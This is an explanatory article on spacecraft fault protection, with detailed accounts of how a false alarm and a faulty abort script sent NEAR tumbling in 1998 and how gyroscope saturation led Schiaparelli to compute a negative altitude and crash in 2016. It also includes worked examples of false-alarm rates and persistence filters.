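# When spacecraft fault protection causes the failure it was built to prevent, and what this teaches about AI agents that correct their own errors

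## What is spacecraft fault protection, and why does it act without asking?

Spacecraft fault protection is the software, hardware and procedures that detect and respond to faults on a spacecraft. Many NASA engineers call it fault management, and European agencies call the onboard part FDIR, for failure detection, isolation and recovery. Much of it runs without any human decision, and people on Earth find out afterwards. The onboard computer compares measurements with limits and, when a measurement stays outside its limits for long enough, switches equipment off, changes to a spare or restarts itself.

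This arrangement has rescued many spacecraft, but it has also damaged or destroyed some because the software misread the situation or responded correctly to the wrong fault. Those accidents now interest people outside spaceflight because developers are building AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps) that repair their own errors without anyone confirming the repair.

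*Fault Protection* (1995), a short statement of practice from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), NASA's centre for robotic planetary missions, describes the task as detecting and responding to "perceived spacecraft faults". The word "perceived" matters because onboard software has only symptoms to work from. In the current edition of its design rules, JPL (2025) distinguishes a fault, the defect itself, from an error, an observable symptom of the defect, and notes that some faults produce no symptom.

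### Why a spacecraft cannot wait for Earth

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres per second. The distance between Earth and Mars ranges from 55.7 to 401 million kilometres, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *Planet Mars in numbers*. Division gives the one-way delay:

- nearest: 55,700,000 ÷ 299,792 ≈ 186 seconds, or 3.1 minutes
- farthest: 401,000,000 ÷ 299,792 ≈ 1,338 seconds, or 22.3 minutes

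Even if a controller responded to a fault instantly, the command would therefore reach Mars between 6 and 45 minutes after the fault. A descent through the Martian atmosphere takes about seven minutes, so a lander has usually landed or crashed before the first signal from its descent reaches Earth. Farther out, the delay grows to hours. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) puts the round trip at about three hours for Cassini, the NASA craft that orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017.

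Travel time is often the smaller part of the wait. NASA communicates with distant spacecraft through the Deep Space Network, whose antenna sites in California, Spain and Australia are about 120 degrees apart so that at least one can always reach a given craft (Gizmodo, *Human Error Caused a $4.1 Million Mishap at NASA's Deep Space Network*). But the antennas at that site may be busy with other missions. The NASA inspector general's *Audit of NASA's Deep Space Network* counted nearly 60 missions on the network and found that over five years missions received between 8,500 and 15,000 fewer tracking hours than they had requested. It also found that mission managers negotiate their slots months in advance. Every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for about two weeks because hot gas from the Sun could corrupt the commands and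 cause unexpected behaviour (JPL, *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*).

Involving human operators also takes time. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft guide for engineers, describes the steps between a fault and the operators' response. The spacecraft has to generate a reading, store it and wait for a scheduled contact to transmit it. Computers on the ground decode and display it. People then have to understand it, discuss it, write commands and get them approved, and they may have to wait again for an antenna to send them.

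Some faults leave no room for any of this. Morgan gives the example of a valve that fails to close after gas has re-pressurised Cassini's fuel tanks. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first bad reading arrived on Earth, well over an hour later. During a powered ascent the margin is shorter still, generally too short even for a crew on board to step in, as NASA points out. Engineers call the time between a fault and its critical consequences the time to criticality, and the basic condition on any response is an inequality:

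time for the fault to show + time to detect it + time to decide + time to act < time to criticality

Usually, onboard software contains the damage from a fault within seconds or minutes, for instance by cutting power to a unit, and people on the ground restore full function days later. Under a rule JPL set in 1995, a fault gets an automatic onboard response only if a response from the ground is not feasible or practical, or if action is needed within two weeks of detection. The ground team handles all other faults and makes the final diagnosis in every case. Designers let the software act alone because it could respond sooner, not because they thought it would judge the fault better than an engineer with the same data and enough time.

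### From a measurement to safe mode

A few parts recur in almost every accident. A gyroscope measures how fast the spacecraft is rotating, and engineers often package gyroscopes with accelerometers in an inertial measurement unit (IMU). A star tracker photographs the stars and uses their pattern to compute the craft's attitude, or orientation. A sun sensor gives only the direction of the Sun. A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel; when it speeds up one way, the spacecraft turns the other way. A thruster turns or pushes the craft by expelling gas. A solar array makes electricity when it faces the Sun, so a craft that loses control of its attitude may soon lose power too. A backup unit is a second copy of a part, ready to take over from the first.

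Battery monitoring is a simple example of the detection and response loop. Suppose a battery normally delivers 28 volts and a sensor reads the voltage once a second (the numbers are only illustrative). A monitor, which is a small piece of software or circuitry, compares each reading with a threshold of 24 volts. A single reading of 23.5 volts may only mean that a motor has just started and drawn a burst of current, so the monitor counts low readings and reports a fault after five in a row. A reading back above the threshold resets the count to zero. The five seconds are called the monitor's persistence.

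Both numbers are compromises, because a lower threshold or a longer persistence makes a false alarm (a report of a fault that does not exist) less likely but lets the battery drain for longer before the spacecraft responds. JPL asks its engineers to set triggers that are not too sensitive but still act early enough to prevent serious harm. The triggers should respond only to unacceptable performance, not to everything unexpected or out of specification. Persistence can also mean how long a warning flag stays set after the condition has ended, which causes separate problems. JPL therefore requires monitors to reflect the spacecraft's present state and clear old symptoms.

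The next step, diagnosis, is usually the least thorough. Low voltage may mean a short circuit, too many instruments running at once, a solar array turned away from the Sun, or a broken voltage sensor. A plausibility check can rule some of these out. If the sensor reads zero volts while the computer that runs on the battery is still working, the sensor is more likely to be at fault. In 1995, JPL required two independent detections to agree before triggering a response if a bad sensor could set it off by mistake and doing so would cause serious damage, such as an irreversible change of hardware. Many monitors are simpler and go straight from a symptom to a preprogrammed action, called the fault response.

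*Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, a 2005 conference paper by Morgan, describes what Cassini would do if one of its three nuclear generators shorted out. When the power electronics sense that the supply has stayed below its threshold for the set time, they isolate all three generators, cut off every non-essential load, recover the voltage, switch the essential equipment back on and set three flags. Once the main computer is running again, it reads the flags, examines each generator, reconnects the healthy ones and puts the spacecraft into safe mode. The electronics have to act first because a general loss of power would also stop the computer, which runs the safe-mode program.

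Morgan explains that, to keep the software simple and predictable, designers assume no second fault will occur until the response to the first is complete, and treat further detections in that interval as symptoms of the first. They also assume that a backup unit is healthy when its twin is not. Hogan (2009), in *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*, written for US satellites in Earth orbit, gives an example: if the inertial unit outputs zero, it must have failed, so the software should switch to the spare. Switching works for a random breakdown but not for a coding error or an undersized bearing, because the spare has the same defect. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure. JPL's current rules state that fault protection is no remedy for design errors.

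In safe mode, a spacecraft does little more than maintain power, temperature and radio contact while it waits for instructions. Typically the computer switches off non-essential equipment, turns the craft to a thermally safe attitude, changes to a low-gain antenna (which is slow but needs much less precise pointing) and abandons the list of commands it was executing. If these aims conflict, JPL ranks safe hardware first, the ability to receive commands second and the ability to transmit third. JPL now gives 14 days as the typical time a spacecraft must be able to stay in safe mode, and wants fault protection to keep working throughout because a second fault may occur while engineers are still studying the first.

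Fault protection can treat even silence as a symptom of a fault. Cassini carried a timer that restarted with every command from Earth. If several days passed without one, the timer ran out and the software treated the craft as unable to receive commands. The software put the craft in safe mode, waited 15 hours and then began trying other combinations of radio equipment until a command got through. From on board, a broken antenna on Earth would have looked the same as a fault in the craft's own radio.

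By 2011 Cassini had entered safe mode six times, by Morgan's count. Cosmic rays caused two of the entries, operators' mistakes caused two more, and an over-sensitive setting in the attitude software caused another. The remaining one came when the team switched on a spare star tracker that was misaligned with its twin. The spacecraft survived all six. But once Cassini was orbiting Saturn, it needed three course adjustments per orbit, and a two-week recovery could have taken it off its planned route. Engineers therefore added a response that switched to the faster main antenna an hour after safe mode began, which raised the downlink from 5 bits per second to 1,896.

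### Stopping safely and carrying on

Safe mode is designed for situations where the spacecraft has time to wait. JPL's general principle is that fault protection preserves the vehicle's health, safety and consumables in every phase of a mission, "except when the completion of time critical events or activities takes priority". Engineers call a design fail-safe if the spacecraft stops, survives and waits for help, and fail-operational if it restores the lost function and carries on, as time-critical events require.

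Whether a spacecraft should enter safe mode after a fault or keep operating depends on whether the mission gets another chance. NASA contrasts a survey satellite that must map most of the Earth five times with a probe that flies once past a comet. The satellite can stop for a few days and then resume its survey. The probe collects all its science in one short encounter, and if it were in safe mode, it would pass the comet with its instruments off. JPL applies the same test to manoeuvres, treating a course correction as mission-critical only if it cannot be delayed.

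A landing is the extreme case of a critical phase, a part of a mission in which stopping to wait would itself lose the mission. An orbiter can wait in safe mode because it stays in orbit, but a lander that switched off its non-essential equipment halfway down and listened for instructions would hit the ground before any arrived. The 1995 practice therefore reverses the usual priorities and ranks completing the event above the spacecraft's safety until the event is over. The current rules require the design to cope even with a computer restart during the event.

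This makes mistakes more harmful just when there is least time to avoid them. A needless response during a quiet cruise may lose some days of observation, but during a descent it can deprive the lander of a sensor or an engine it needs within seconds. In 1995, JPL required that a false alarm not endanger the mission, but made this only a goal during critical events. The 2025 edition is stricter and requires that spacecraft tolerate false alarms "at all times throughout the mission", though for cheaper, higher-risk missions this is only a recommendation. It is unclear how far a rule can ensure this during a landing, since a descent leaves so little chance to undo anything.

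Many missions need both aims at different times. A Mars rover launches, cruises, lands and then drives, and the right response to the same symptom changes from phase to phase. JPL wants such changes tied to the spacecraft's overall mode, because operators who have to adjust dozens of separate thresholds and switches before a landing can easily miss one.

### What counts as a case

Nearly every spacecraft has some fault protection, so its presence in an accident doesn't show that it caused the accident. A case counts as harmful fault protection only if an investigation found that a detection or response meant to protect the spacecraft caused the harm or made it worse. This excludes spacecraft that were lost because a monitor was missing, and those whose safe mode worked as intended but could not save a broken part.

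Borderline cases involve ordinary control logic. The software that steers a spacecraft also receives warning flags from its sensors and decides which readings to use. If it mishandles a flag or a reading, the craft can be lost even though no fault response malfunctioned. Schiaparelli, a European lander that crashed on Mars in 2016, is one such case. These accidents are good evidence that software can act irreversibly on a wrong estimate of the vehicle's state. They are weaker evidence against fault protection itself, so a count of fault protection failures should list them separately.

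## What happens when the alarm is false?

On 20 December 1998, a safety monitor on the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) spacecraft shut down a healthy engine within a second of ignition. The automatic response to the shutdown left the spacecraft tumbling, and its thrusters burned 29 kilograms of fuel over the next eight and a half hours. NEAR reached its target, the asteroid Eros, 13 months late. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the spacecraft for NASA, appointed a review board. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) reconstructs the events from the little data that survived.

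### A limit that a normal engine start could exceed

NEAR was 238,000 kilometres from Eros and moving more slowly than the asteroid. To catch up, it had to make four burns. The first and largest was to add 650 metres per second in 15 minutes. Small thrusters fired for 200 seconds to push the liquid oxidiser against the tank outlets, and then the main engine lit.

During any burn, software monitored the accelerometers for sideways acceleration above 0.10 metres per second squared, which could mean that the thrust was out of control. This engine always started abruptly, and because the propulsion module was fixed to the main structure at only one end, the jolt bent the spacecraft slightly. The accelerometers picked up the flexing and probably registered more than 0.15, and the software ended the burn.

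The accelerometers measured the acceleration correctly. The alarm was false because nothing was wrong with the engine, and engineers had set the limit below what a normal start could produce.

The main engine had fired once before, in July 1997, and caused a similar jolt, but the spike stayed under the limit. Santo (2002), NEAR's system engineer, recalls in *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance* that nobody could explain the spike, so the team put it down to measurement error. Santo calls it "merely luck" that the 1997 burn did not abort too, since the spacecraft was 10% heavier then. NASA's *False Alarm Mitigation Techniques*, a guide to designing self-testing electronics, recommends tracing every anomaly that matches no known failure to its root cause. If the team had explained the spike in 1997, it would have had 17 months to change one number, the limit.

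Hoffman and colleagues warn that a wrong parameter can be as deadly as an error in the program itself, and recommend the same review and testing for both. (Lunar Trailblazer, a NASA Moon probe, also carried a wrong threshold, in its case for voltage.)

### From a stopped engine to a tumbling spacecraft

An aborted burn should have been a minor setback. The spacecraft was supposed to turn its solar panels to the Sun and wait in safe mode, and the team had loaded commands for a second attempt the next day.

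The abort script, a 34-second list of commands to run after the engine stopped, lacked the command to return attitude control from the thrusters to the reaction wheels. The thrusters therefore began the 19-degree turn towards the safe attitude and set the spacecraft rotating at about one degree per second. The script then cut power to the thrusters 24 seconds after the abort. That left the wheels to stop a rotation that was too fast for them, and NEAR swung past the Sun. When the panels had not faced the Sun for 300 seconds, fault protection moved the spacecraft to a more basic safe mode.

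Reaction wheels can absorb only a limited amount of rotation. Beyond that, the spacecraft has to fire thrusters to remove the excess, which engineers call a momentum dump. NEAR's first dump began 38 minutes after the abort, once heaters had warmed the thrusters, and lasted almost five minutes. The thrusters still had power for a few seconds after it ended. Because of the missing command, they also still controlled pointing, so they fired to turn the craft back to the Sun and added rotation again. A second dump followed immediately and ran past its 300-second limit, which triggered a fault protection rule that switched to the backup attitude computer. Starting that computer restored the default settings, including control by the reaction wheels, and so undid the script error.

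The dumping should have ended there, about 48 minutes after the abort, but it continued. Every 300 seconds the rule swapped the two attitude computers again. After five swaps it reached its limit and stopped swapping them, so later dumps could run longer, the longest for more than 1,000 seconds. Hoffman and colleagues counted 15 dumps, with thousands of thruster firings. The panels spent so long facing away from the Sun that the battery ran low. Low-voltage protection then switched off the data recorder to save power, which erased the detailed record of events since the abort.

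Controllers on Earth saw the engine stop almost 21 minutes after it happened and lost the signal 37 seconds later. NASA JPL's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Aborted* (1998), a pair of bulletins from those two days, records that controllers were trying to regain contact on the assumption that NEAR had gone into safe mode. After 27 hours a signal arrived. NEAR was pointing steadily at the Sun with a full battery.

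NEAR flew past Eros on 23 December at a distance of 3,827 kilometres and took more than 1,000 pictures. On 3 January, with the limit on sideways acceleration raised, the main engine burned for 24 minutes without trouble and put NEAR on course to return on 14 February 2000. Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar write in *NEAR Mission Design* that losing another 15 kilograms of fuel would have made a rendezvous impossible. Propellant residue had also dirtied the camera's optics. According to Santo, the small thrusters worked less efficiently afterwards, probably because some had fired cold while the craft tumbled.

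The 13-month delay resulted from both the false alarm and a faulty abort script. The board judged that with a correct script, the team could probably have recovered NEAR in time for one of the backup burns and entered orbit in January 1999 as planned.

### What the board could not explain

The NEAR team found the cause of the abort within two days. The missing command had been in the script for the 1997 burn, and nobody could establish when or why it disappeared. Between the two burns, the team had adopted a new scripting tool and copied some old scripts into it by hand. Before the 1998 burn, they had rehearsed a successful burn, but not an aborted one, on a simulator built from copies of the flight computers. When investigators later ran abort cases, the script error caused damage every time.

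The board ran 128 simulations, which matched the flight reasonably well for only about the first 47 minutes after the abort. Unless the investigators added another fault, the simulated spacecraft always settled down soon after the switch to the backup computer, while the real one took hours.

Noisy gyroscopes are the best lead. When contact resumed, all three were in a coarse mode that they normally enter only if the craft rotates faster than about 11 degrees per second. No simulation of the abort came near that rate. When investigators forced the simulated gyroscopes into coarse mode, the simulator kept dumping momentum as NEAR had, but only with seven to ten times the noise measured in flight. The dumping then continued until they reduced the noise, whereas NEAR had two long quiet periods between bouts of dumping and recovered without help. Oxidiser sloshing in half-full tanks may have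 contributed, but the models of it were too uncertain to tell. The board found no sign of broken hardware or a cosmic-ray hit. It found 17 software errors, some of which could have prolonged the recovery, but even together they did not account for it.

The board found that the fault protection rules did everything their designers had specified and kept the battery from draining completely. But it also found that the rules may have made the recovery longer, and it called their failure to prevent the fuel loss "a clear design flaw". Writing more than two years later, Santo still had no satisfactory explanation.

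NEAR is therefore strong evidence that a false alarm can start an accident and that an untested response can make it serious. But nobody can say how much of the 29 kilograms of fuel was lost because of the missing command, since most of it was probably used during the unexplained hours.

### How often an alarm is right

A monitor that is right 99% of the time sounds trustworthy, but most of its alarms can still be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault occurs in 1 burn in 1,000. The monitor catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy burns. In 100,000 burns:

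- 100 burns have a fault, and the monitor catches 99 of them
- 99,900 burns are healthy, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 999 of them

That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are right, or about 9%. The same calculation in probabilities is known as Bayes' theorem:

P(fault, given an alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

The result is low because healthy burns are so common that the 1% of them that set off false alarms outnumber the faulty burns. Catching more faults hardly helps, since even if the monitor missed none, only 9.1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that figure to 50%. The more reliable the engine is, the more likely an alarm is to be false. If only 1 burn in 10,000 has a fault, about 1% of the same monitor's alarms are real.

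Error rates are rarely known this precisely for real systems. An engine that has fired once, as NEAR's had, gives almost no statistics, so engineers have to estimate the rates from the failure rates of individual parts. *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, by Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, describes how NASA planned to do this for its Space Launch System, a rocket that carries crews. An abort trigger detects an emergency and recommends that the crew escape. The method traces every sensor, electronics box and computer between the measurement and the recommendation, and identifies which failures would cause a false alarm and which would hide a real emergency. This gives bounds on both error rates. The method doesn't test the thresholds themselves, so a limit that was wrong from the start, like NEAR's, would need a separate check.

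### When a response is worth its cost

An alarm that is right 9% of the time may still justify stopping an engine. It depends on what each mistake costs.

Let q be the chance that the alarm is right. Let M be the cost of missing a fault, meaning the extra loss if the software ignores a real fault instead of responding to it. Let N be the cost of a needless response. Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of q × M, because it does harm only if the fault is real. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − q) × N, because it is a mistake only if there is no fault. Responding is the better choice when

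q × M > (1 − q) × N, or equivalently M ÷ N > (1 − q) ÷ q

At q = 0.09, the right-hand side is 0.91 ÷ 0.09, or about ten, so a missed fault must do at least ten times as much harm as a needless response.

By this rule, the decision to let NEAR's software abort a burn on weak evidence looks reasonable. Suppose, again only for illustration, that losing the mission counts as a loss of 100 units, that ignoring a real fault would lose the mission, and that a clean abort with another attempt the next day counts as a loss of 1. Then M is 99, N is 1, and the ratio is far above ten, so the software should abort even though ten alarms in eleven are false.

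If the abort procedure itself has a one-in-ten chance of losing the mission, the expected loss from an abort becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. M falls to 89.1, because aborting no longer reliably saves a spacecraft with a real fault, and N rises to 10.9. The ratio of M to N is now about 8, so the better choice is to let the engine run, even though the engine and the monitor are unchanged. A designer who assumes that the response will work, as NEAR's team did without running an abort case, is basing the rule on a guess instead of a tested figure.

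The rule can also be a reason to have no monitor at all. Melcher and colleagues conclude that engineers should leave out an abort trigger whose error rates are too high, because it would waste missions or fail to protect the crew. In its handbook, NASA applies the same standard to every detection and response. The benefit must outweigh the added complexity, and the combination must not raise the mission's overall risk. NASA also warns engineers against continually adding protection for the protection.

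N is easy to underestimate because designers tend to think of a needless response as a short interruption. After the abort, NEAR's response involved two kinds of safe mode, several processors that handed control to one another, and time limits that were often the same 300 seconds, so the outcome could depend on which of two rules acted first. Every extra branch added another way for a needless response to do harm, and the board thought the safe modes were too complex.

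### Three readings in a row

The usual defence against false alarms is persistence, for instance the "three-strike" counter that NASA mentions. If the readings are independent, the effect is dramatic. Take the 1% and 99% from the earlier example as rates for a single reading, and let the monitor take exactly three:

- false alarm: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million
- fault caught: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.970, so the monitor misses about 3% of faults instead of 1%

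The monitor misses three times as many faults, but false alarms become 10,000 times rarer, and 99.9% of alarms now indicate a real fault.

Before any reading, the odds of a fault are 1 to 999. Each independent bad reading multiplies those odds by 99 (0.99 ÷ 0.01). They are about 1 to 10 after one bad reading, 10 to 1 after two, and 970 to 1 after three. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a fault monitor that works similarly. It uses conditional probability to weigh a series of detections and filter out occasional false alarms, instead of counting detections up to a fixed number.

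False alarms are more likely during a long burn because the monitor makes more checks. At 25 checks a second, it makes 22,500 in 15 minutes. With a 1% error rate per check, a monitor that acted on single readings would almost certainly stop a healthy engine within the first minute. One that required three bad readings in a row would still stop about 2% of healthy burns. A longer burn also gives the monitor more chances to detect a lasting fault, so waiting for three bad readings usually causes a short delay rather than a missed fault.

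These gains depend on the readings being independent, and during an engine start they are not. Random electrical noise can push one reading over the limit and leave the next one normal, but a jolt to the structure affects every reading until the shaking stops. Suppose the first reading in a healthy burn still has a 1% chance of being too high, but each reading after a high one has a 90% chance of being high. The false alarm rate is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%.

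| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms in healthy burns | Faults missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad reading | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Three in a row, independent | 0.0001% | 3% | 99.9% |
| Three in a row, one shared cause | 0.81% | 3% | 11% |

In the last row the filter has achieved almost nothing. If the jolt always outlasts the three readings, it achieves nothing at all.

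NEAR's software filtered its accelerometer data by taking 100 readings a second and averaging them in groups of four before comparing them with the limit. Averaging four readings halves the typical size of independent errors, but it doesn't reduce a jolt that is present in all four. The jolt came with every start of the main engine, rather than with a 1% chance. Once the spacecraft was light enough for the jolt to exceed the limit, every burn would have aborted until someone changed the software.

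Voting has the same weakness. NASA recommends it as a defence against false alarms. Several computers analyse the same test data, and the system declares a fault only if a majority agree. This protects against one bad computer, but any number of computers reading NEAR's accelerometers would have agreed to stop the engine. Sensors can also fail together, as they did when a space shuttle shut down a healthy engine in flight. Melcher and colleagues therefore count both random failures and common-cause failures of redundant parts.

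A filter against a start-up jolt has to use the jolt's timing, which is predictable because the flight software commands the ignition. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during the brief jolt, or at least filtered them more heavily or raised the limit. A real fault at ignition would go undetected while the accelerometers were ignored, so that period has to outlast the jolt but still leave enough time to act before a real fault does serious damage.

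Some transients are harder to foresee. In early February 2000, days before NEAR's arrival at Eros, engineers switched its inertial unit off and on to prepare for a small burn. The gyroscopes briefly gave invalid readings as they started up, and the software responded by dumping momentum and putting the craft into safe mode. This time the craft recovered quickly. Santo reports that nobody found out why it had happened on that one occasion, and that the team left the accelerometers on for the rest of the mission. A lander can't avoid its most violent transients, because it has to go through them to reach the ground. NASA warns in its handbook that wind gusts and the jerk of an opening parachute can both look like failures to a monitor.

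## How did one second of sensor saturation crash Schiaparelli?

On 19 October 2016, the European lander Schiaparelli dropped its parachute and then shut off its engines 3.7 kilometres above Mars, because its software had calculated that the lander was below the ground. It hit the surface at about 150 metres per second. The calculation had gone wrong a minute and a half earlier, when the opening parachute made the lander swing faster than its gyroscopes could measure.

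Schiaparelli was a test of landing technology for a later rover mission. During the descent it transmitted a small part of its data, which its mothership, the Trace Gas Orbiter, recorded. The European Space Agency (ESA) set up an independent inquiry board under its inspector general. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, the public version of the board's report, gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
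|---|---|
| 14:42:22 | Accelerometers detect the atmosphere |
| 14:45:23 | Parachute opens; a gyroscope saturates about a second later |
| 14:46:03 | Front heat shield drops away |
| 14:46:19 | Radar altimeter switches on |
| 14:46:46 | Software starts using the radar despite a failed check |
| 14:46:49 | Back shell and parachute separate |
| 14:46:51 | Engines start |
| 14:46:54 | Engines stop |
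| 14:47:28 | Impact, 37 seconds before the planned landing |

### A swing too fast to measure

Schiaparelli carried one inertial measurement unit. Its designers included redundancy only where engineering standards required it (Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2022, *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design*).

The software took a starting attitude from a Sun sensor before entry. It then multiplied each rotation rate from the gyroscopes by the time since the last reading and added the result to the previous attitude, so one bad rate leaves an error in every later attitude until some other measurement corrects it.

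The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues found in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (2018) that rotation about one axis exceeded 187.5 degrees per second, the gyroscope's limit. A sensor is saturated when its input exceeds the largest value it can report.

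The inertial unit marks saturation by setting a flag, a single bit in its output. The flag stayed on for about one second. The project team had believed that it would clear after 15 milliseconds. For as long as it was on, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning at exactly the limit, always in the same direction. With a round figure of 150 degrees per second, the assumed rotation is:

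- over 15 milliseconds: 150 × 0.015 = 2.25 degrees
- over one second: 150 × 1 = 150 degrees

At the real limit of 187.5 degrees per second, the results are 2.8 and 187.5 degrees. The actual error was about 165 degrees, which doesn't have to match 187.5 because the error is the difference between the assumed rotation and the real one, and "one second" is approximate.

The lander tilted far less. In a smooth swing, the largest angle equals the peak rate divided by 2π times the frequency, so a swing that just reaches the limit goes 187.5 ÷ (2π × 2.5), or about 12 degrees, to either side. It also changes direction every 0.2 seconds. For at least half of that second, the lander was turning the opposite way or more slowly than the limit, while the software kept adding rotation in one direction. The saturation flag stayed set after the rate had dropped below the limit, which JPL's rule about clearing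 old symptoms is meant to prevent.

### From a wrong attitude to a negative altitude

The fast swinging lasted about four seconds, and afterwards the lander hung within three degrees of upright. But the software estimated that it was almost upside down, with its front shield facing the sky. The error had no visible effect for the next half minute. The front shield came off on a timer, 40 seconds after the parachute opened, so its release didn't depend on attitude or altitude.

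The altitude calculation did. A radar altimeter measures slant range, the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software has to convert this into height:

altitude = slant range × cos(angle between the beam and the vertical)

The cosine is close to 1 for small angles, zero at 90 degrees and negative beyond that. If a lander hangs straight down and the radar measures 4,000 metres, the computed altitude depends on how long the flag was on:

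| Flag stays on for | Attitude error | Computed altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds, at 150 degrees per second | 2.25 degrees | 3,997 metres |
| Half a second, at 150 degrees per second | 75 degrees | 1,035 metres |
| One second, at 150 degrees per second | 150 degrees | −3,464 metres |
| About one second, as in the flight | 165 degrees | −3,864 metres |

The lander's computed position was nearly four kilometres underground because the saturation lasted longer than the team expected. If it had lasted only as long as they expected, the same mistake would have put the computed altitude off by three metres.

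### A consistency check that changed nothing

Schiaparelli's software detected the conflict. Once the radar was on, a consistency check compared the changes in velocity and altitude from the radar with those from the inertial unit. The check failed for more than five seconds. A time-out rule then made the software use the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible.

The engineers who designed this logic had considered only faults in the radar. If the check failed, the software would wait and then combine the radar's range with the estimated attitude, as it would have done without waiting if the check had passed. Tolker-Nielsen writes that the software had correctly found an inconsistency "but was instructed to mix inconsistent information".

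The time-out had a sound reason, because a lander that rejects its only altimeter will certainly crash. The radar was also working properly. The flaw was that the design treated the attitude estimate as perfect, so the software could not replace the estimate whatever the check found.

The remaining steps followed within seconds. The software was supposed to release the back shell and parachute once the altitude fell below a computed limit, and a negative altitude was below any limit. The engines then started. The rule for stopping them used the lander's energy, which for each kilogram is

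energy = gravity × altitude + ½ × speed²

At a computed altitude of about −3,600 metres and Martian gravity of 3.7 metres per second squared, the potential energy term is −13,320 joules per kilogram. The total energy could have been above zero only if the lander had been falling faster than 163 metres per second, and it was moving more slowly than that even at impact. The software therefore switched the engines off after three seconds, as soon as the thruster logic allowed. They should have fired for about 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The lander then activated its ground systems, and its surface instruments returned one packet of data while it was still falling.

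The parachute, radar, separation mechanisms and engines all worked, and the board found no fault in the inertial unit. ESA reproduced the behaviour in simulations by feeding the same erroneous data to the control system. This explanation is therefore much better supported than the one for NEAR's long tumble. The consistency check and its time-out were the only fault protection in the chain, and they let the error through without causing it. The rest was ordinary navigation software.

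### Four root causes and one wrong number

The board named four root causes:

- the parachute model predicted much gentler motion than the lander experienced
- the saturation flag stayed on too long, and the navigation software handled saturation badly
- the project's approach to fault protection and robust design was insufficient
- the project managed subcontractors and accepted hardware without recording how long the flag lasted

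Parachutes that open at about twice the speed of sound are hard to model. ESA's simulator did not include the way the canopy's area pulses as it fills. The board found that this pulsing alone could explain the high rotation rates. When NASA and JPL ran a more detailed model, the rotation rate exceeded the gyroscope's limit in many of the simulated openings. The board concluded that engineers should have expected saturation. Some of the project's simulations had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, but nobody had studied the worst case around those results.

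The 15-millisecond figure for the flag's persistence went uncorrected because no test in the programme could show it was wrong. Nobody measured the persistence when the unit was delivered or tested the unit's behaviour in saturation afterwards. The prime contractor, not the supplier, wrote the mathematical model of the unit for the simulations. On the test bench, engineers could check the unit's wiring and polarity but couldn't feed it simulated motion. The software also contained an error in the sign of the saturated rate, but later tests showed that this had no influence on the crash, since a large rotation does as much damage in either direction.

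Tolker-Nielsen calls the flag's long persistence the "fundamental cause" and adds that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. In that case, the other root causes would probably have gone unnoticed, a point also made by Jan Woerner, then ESA's director general. A later lander might then have inherited software that still had no defence against a wrong attitude.

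A constant shortage of funds led the project to switch from redundant electronics to a single set partway through development. Launch opportunities to Mars come only every 26 months, and the board found that pressure to launch in 2016 allowed "undue shortcuts" in fault protection. The board did not accept the lack of spare hardware as an excuse for the simple logic, since the lander had several kinds of measurement to compare.

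### Checks that could have caught the error

The board recommended five plausibility checks, without claiming that the list was complete:

- compare the attitude with other evidence
- reject an altitude below zero
- reject an impossible change in altitude, such as from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second
- reject a downward acceleration greater than gravity during the final descent
- compare altitude or acceleration with the timeline predicted before the flight

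The lander could have made the first check with its radar alone. If it had been nearly upside down, as its estimated attitude implied, the radar would have pointed at the sky and received no echo, so every echo from the ground was evidence against that estimate.

The acceleration check, which the board suggested only for the final descent, might have worked even before the radar came on. During steady descent under a parachute, drag roughly balances gravity, and the accelerometers measure about 3.7 metres per second squared towards the parachute. If the software's attitude estimate was wrong by 165 degrees, it would count almost all of this drag as downward acceleration and add it to gravity, giving about 7.3 metres per second squared, nearly twice gravity.

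After rejecting a value, the lander still needs an altitude estimate, so the board also asked for backup modes. It believed that a landing "could potentially have been achieved" even after the software had mishandled the saturation. Its main suggestion was to use the radar to find the lander's tilt. Ball and colleagues describe the radar as having a central beam and three outer beams, spaced evenly around it and angled 20 degrees outwards. If a lander hangs straight down 4,000 metres above level ground, each outer beam measures about 4,260 metres. If it tilts so that one outer beam moves 10 degrees closer to the vertical, that range falls to about 4,060 metres and the other two rise to about 4,470. The lander can use these differences to calculate its tilt in two directions without a gyroscope.

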